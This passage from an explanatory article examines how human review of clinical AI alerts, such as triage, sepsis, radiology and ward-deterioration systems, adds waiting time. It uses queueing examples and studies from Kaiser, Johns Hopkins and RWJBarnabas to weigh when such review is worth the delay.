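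The figures for W are therefore not forecasts for any hospital, but the same pattern holds in real departments, where a fixed number of extra seconds adds far more delay when staff are nearly always busy.

### Who bears the extra wait

Staff do not make a visibly collapsing patient wait in line. Suppose one patient in ten is marked as urgent, and the nurse at the desk with eight arrivals per hour always takes urgent patients first once she finishes with her current patient. By the standard formula for a queue with priorities, urgent patients wait about five minutes and the others wait 26. The average wait is still 24 minutes, because changing the order moves waiting time from some patients to others without reducing the total.

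When human review adds 30 seconds per patient, urgent patients wait about six minutes and the others wait 46 minutes. Almost all of the extra delay falls on patients nobody has marked as urgent.

Most patients in line can wait safely, but a few can't. A man with a tear in his aorta who walks in looking well and says his back hurts joins the ordinary line. A triage model might help the nurse recognise a patient like him. A display that takes longer to read could make her more likely to catch his condition when he reaches the desk, but it could also make him wait another 20 minutes before he gets there.

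Software that marks urgent scans on a radiologist's list changes the order in the same way. The patients it marks have their scans read sooner, while each of the others waits slightly longer, including those whose emergency it has missed.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, diagnostic speed stayed stable even though the number of scans rose by 16%, and patient mortality did not change.

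A stable speed under a growing load is consistent with the AI saving some time, but other changes could have the same result. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. If that figure covers the same scans as the 16% increase, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading them each month, and those who remained may have been faster readers or chest specialists.

Radiologists also disagreed with the AI less over time, rejecting 30% of the clots it reported at first but only 12% by the second year. Agreeing is usually quicker than justifying a disagreement, so this may have helped to keep reviews fast. Whether it was a good way to save time depends on how many of the accepted clots were real, which can't be determined from the rejection rate alone.

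### Sepsis alerts confirmed within three hours

An alert that nobody notices has no useful review time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. It contrasts this with TREWS, a sepsis warning system that Johns Hopkins University researchers developed with nurses and intensive-care physicians. Clinicians evaluate each TREWS alert and confirm it if they suspect sepsis.

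Roy Adams and colleagues studied TREWS at five hospitals in 2022 and compared patients by how quickly a clinician had confirmed the alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when the alert was confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply a mortality of about 14.3% with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% with slower or no confirmation.

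Nobody randomised how fast clinicians responded, so the data don't show that a three-hour delay in review causes three more deaths in every hundred patients. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a patient whose alert stayed open for more than three hours may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, which could have affected survival with or without the alert.

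To see how large an effect a busy shift could have on its own, suppose that confirming an alert has no effect on anyone, and that 1,000 patients come in on quiet shifts and 1,000 on busy ones.

| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| Confirmed within three hours | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 98 | 60 | 158 (15.8%) |
| Not confirmed in time | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
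| Deaths among them | 42 | 140 | 182 (18.2%) |

Patients with fast confirmation die less often by 2.4 percentage points, but the alert did not cause this difference. Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible, but records seldom show how stretched a team was overnight. The real effect is probably not zero, since early treatment of sepsis saves lives. The bias could also make fast confirmation look less beneficial than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look most ill.

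The study also compared fast review with slow or missing review. It had no group in which treatment started without a clinician's confirmation, so it can't show whether requiring confirmation is worth the time it adds.

A randomised trial in an emergency department in Thailand provides better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those who received standard care. At three hours the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. Staff in the alert group had one more thing to read but still treated more patients on time, so the alert saved more time than it took to read, because it led them to suspect sepsis earlier.

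### Kaiser's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, added a stage of human review to its Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the monitor calculates the risk that each Kaiser ward patient in northern California will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. An alert appears when that risk reaches 8%.

In a two-hospital pilot, clinicians saw the scores on a dashboard. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser then took the scores off the ward screens and had a nurse at a remote site receive the alerts, to protect ward staff from alert fatigue. This nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, and they review the case together. The rapid-response nurse then assesses the patient and consults the physician.

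Two nurses and a physician are involved between the score and any treatment. This is slow, but there is time for these steps because the warning comes up to 12 hours ahead. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that rapid-response nurses have three hours from the alert to assess the patient and act, and that they have consistently followed the required steps more than 90% of the time. When the warning comes the full 12 hours ahead, a response at the three-hour limit uses only a quarter of that time. Triage nurses don't have this margin because they have to choose a level within minutes.

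Staffing also limits delays. AHRQ reports that Kaiser dedicated the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses to each hospital. At 40 hours a week each, they cover all 168 hours of the week, so one nurse is always on duty. That nurse has no regular patients. Paulson and colleagues put the total at about 16,000 alerts per year in 21 hospitals, or about two per hospital per day. If each alert took an hour, the nurse on duty would spend less than a tenth of the time on them, and an alert would rarely have to wait while the nurse finished the previous one.

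The 21 hospitals together produce fewer than two alerts per hour. If a remote nurse took 20 minutes to review a chart, which is a guess, one nurse working alone would finish each review an average of 51 minutes after the alert. With two nurses sharing the queue, the average would fall to 22 minutes.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 15,487 hospital stays that triggered an alert at sites where the programme was running with 28,462 stays that would have triggered one at sites where it had not yet started. Mortality within 30 days was 15.8% with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

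These results are encouraging for the programme as a whole but provide little evidence about the remote review. Kaiser did not randomise patients, and no hospital in the main analysis sent alerts straight to the ward for comparison. Escobar and colleagues could not identify when clinicians acted after an alert or what those clinicians did, and found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality. They acknowledge that a broader change in hospital culture might account for it.

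They also checked whether attention to flagged patients harmed other patients, which studies of alerts often leave out. Among more than 500,000 stays without an alert, mortality was no higher where the programme was running. Patients without an alert did leave hospital slightly more slowly there, with a discharge rate 2% lower (95% confidence interval 1% to 3%). That may be because flagged patients took up staff time, or because of something the adjustment did not account for.

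### Alerts that bypass the bedside nurse

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores how likely a hospital patient is to decline from 0 to 100. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that a committee had chosen to send the highest alerts to the rapid response team rather than to the bedside nurse or the responsible physician, to reduce administrative work and prevent delays. Team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert.

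Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the system sends no phone message about patients already receiving intensive or comfort care, or about those with a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

In a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues evaluated the change. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises their results for 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals.

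| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in which the rapid response team was activated | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The unadjusted reduction was 24%, so some of it came from differences between the patients. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Pennic takes this as proof that earlier bedside evaluation prevents such transfers, but a comparison of two periods cannot prove that. The researchers themselves credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and direct messages to the teams.

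None of those outcomes measures time, so the study doesn't show how many minutes the direct messages saved. After the change, people still decided whether to activate the team, and they did not activate it in more than 60% of high-risk stays.

Kaiser added a reviewer and RWJBarnabas removed one, yet both reported fewer deaths. Neither system relies on a ward nurse to notice a score and call for help while looking after several other patients. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, trace most failures of rapid response systems to the stage of monitoring patients and calling the team, which depends on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. The number of people who review an alert may matter less than whether the first person to receive it is free to act.

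That suggests a limit on how many alerts such a person should get. At Duke University Hospital, a deterioration system introduced in May 2025 sends 8.7 notifications a day to the charge nurse of the hospital's response team, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. If each took 20 minutes, they would take nearly three hours a day in total, which is manageable. By a later count, the system had sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, or almost three per stay, so many of the reviews were of patients the team already knew about.

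Direct alerts don't always reduce deaths. Escobar and colleagues cite a 2014 randomised trial in which Kollef and colleagues tested sending deterioration alerts to a rapid response team. Patients had shorter stays when clinicians saw their alerts, but intensive-care admissions and mortality did not change. That trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study but more rigorously designed.

### When review is worth the wait

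A hospital can have staff review every output before anyone acts, review only the uncertain ones, or review actions afterwards. The triage desk with eight arrivals per hour allows a rough comparison of the first two options.

Suppose the model is wrong about 15 of every 100 patients, and eight of those errors are among the 20 patients with the least certain predictions. Suppose also that a 30-second human check catches half of the errors among the patients checked and never makes a correct answer wrong.

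| | Check everyone | Check the uncertain fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught per 100 patients | 7.5 | 4 |
| Extra time in the system, all 100 patients together | 1,875 minutes | 268 minutes |
| Extra patient-minutes per error caught | 250 | 67 |

Checking the other 80 patients as well catches 3.5 more errors and adds about 460 patient-minutes of waiting for each one. No department should accept that delay to correct a level 4 that should have been a level 5, but most would accept it to catch a bleed around the brain, particularly since most of the waiting falls on people with sprains and sore throats, for whom it matters less.

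The comparison depends on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors. In the Swedish trial, the model was wrong about one and a half times as often when its confidence was low. At that ratio, the uncertain fifth would contain only about four of the 15 errors, and the check would catch two of them. The check would take about 130 patient-minutes per error caught, still less than checking everyone, but 11 of the 15 errors would go unchecked. Most of the language models that Zhu and colleagues tested were at least as confident in their severe under-triage as in their correct answers, so a check based on stated confidence would do little to catch those models' worst mistakes.

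The desk's workload matters at least as much. With four arrivals per hour instead of eight, checking everyone adds only about 20 patient-minutes per error caught. A hospital could therefore show the full display for everyone at quiet times and only for patients whose risk is uncertain when the waiting room is full. But nurses may make more mistakes when they are rushed, which is when this rule would give them the least information.

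Reviewing every case is easiest to defend when there are few cases, the action is hard to undo and the patient can safely wait. Kaiser's alerts meet these conditions. So do skin-cancer referrals in which software classifies photographs of moles and a dermatologist checks those classified as harmless before the patient is discharged. A patient sent home with a melanoma may not return for a year, and delaying a reassuring letter by a day does no harm.

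The main drawback of having a dermatologist recheck moles that the software calls harmless is the specialist time it takes. Suppose the software calls 600 of 1,000 moles harmless, and four of those are melanomas. At two minutes each, the second reads would take 20 hours. If the dermatologist found three of the four melanomas, that would be just under seven hours for each one found. The same 20 hours would cover 80 appointments of 15 minutes for patients whose moles the software had flagged, some of whom also have melanomas. If the second reads delayed those appointments by a fortnight, the service would diagnose the three melanomas sooner but those among the flagged patients later. Reading only the 150 photographs about which the software was least sure would take five hours, but would miss any melanoma that it had confidently called harmless.

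The dermatologist must also be able to disagree with the software. After several hundred harmless moles in a row, a dermatologist who knows the software's conclusion may start to accept it without examining each mole carefully, in which case the review still adds time but no longer works as a check.

Acting on an alert before anyone reviews it makes sense when delay is dangerous and staff can easily reverse the action. A suspected cardiac arrest is the clearest case. In Copenhagen, a full response to every alert would have added little to the total number of urgent ambulance trips. A service with spare vehicles could send them automatically, and the dispatcher, still on the line, could call them back if the patient is awake and talking. In an emergency department, an alert could start a repeat of the vital signs or an electrocardiogram without anyone's approval.

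Upgrades can often take effect before review, provided they don't use up scarce beds, but downgrades should wait for it. If software moved patients from level 2 to level 4 and a nurse reviewed the changes at the end of the hour, patients downgraded by mistake could be harmed while they waited for her to find the error.

### Timing an interval or a note

The 30 seconds in the queue example is an assumption, and the experiments with uncertainty displays can't be used to estimate the time a range would add for a nurse who is seeing a patient while others wait. The added time could be close to zero if she ignores the range, or minutes if she asks a physician because of it.

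A provenance note such as "Oxygen saturation missing" takes two seconds to read but perhaps a minute to act on. The extra time is worthwhile if the measurement shows a saturation of 88%. If the note appeared for one patient in ten, it would add an average of about six seconds per patient, the same as 30 seconds for one in five, and the time in the system would again rise from 30 minutes to about 33.

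A hospital could measure the added time by randomly choosing which patients' levels are shown with an interval and timing each triage. Triage times vary a lot, so the groups would have to be large. If the standard deviation is six minutes, as the queue example assumes, the hospital would need about 2,260 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference. A department with 60,000 visits per year would see enough patients for both groups in four weeks.

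A study would need about 20,000 patients in each group to detect a ten-second difference, although in the queue example even ten seconds would add nearly five minutes to everyone's time in the system. Timing nurses on the same simulated patients with each version of the screen is more practical for differences that small. The log should also record what the nurse did with the extra seconds, because puzzling over a range delays the queue as much as looking at the patient again for the same length of time.
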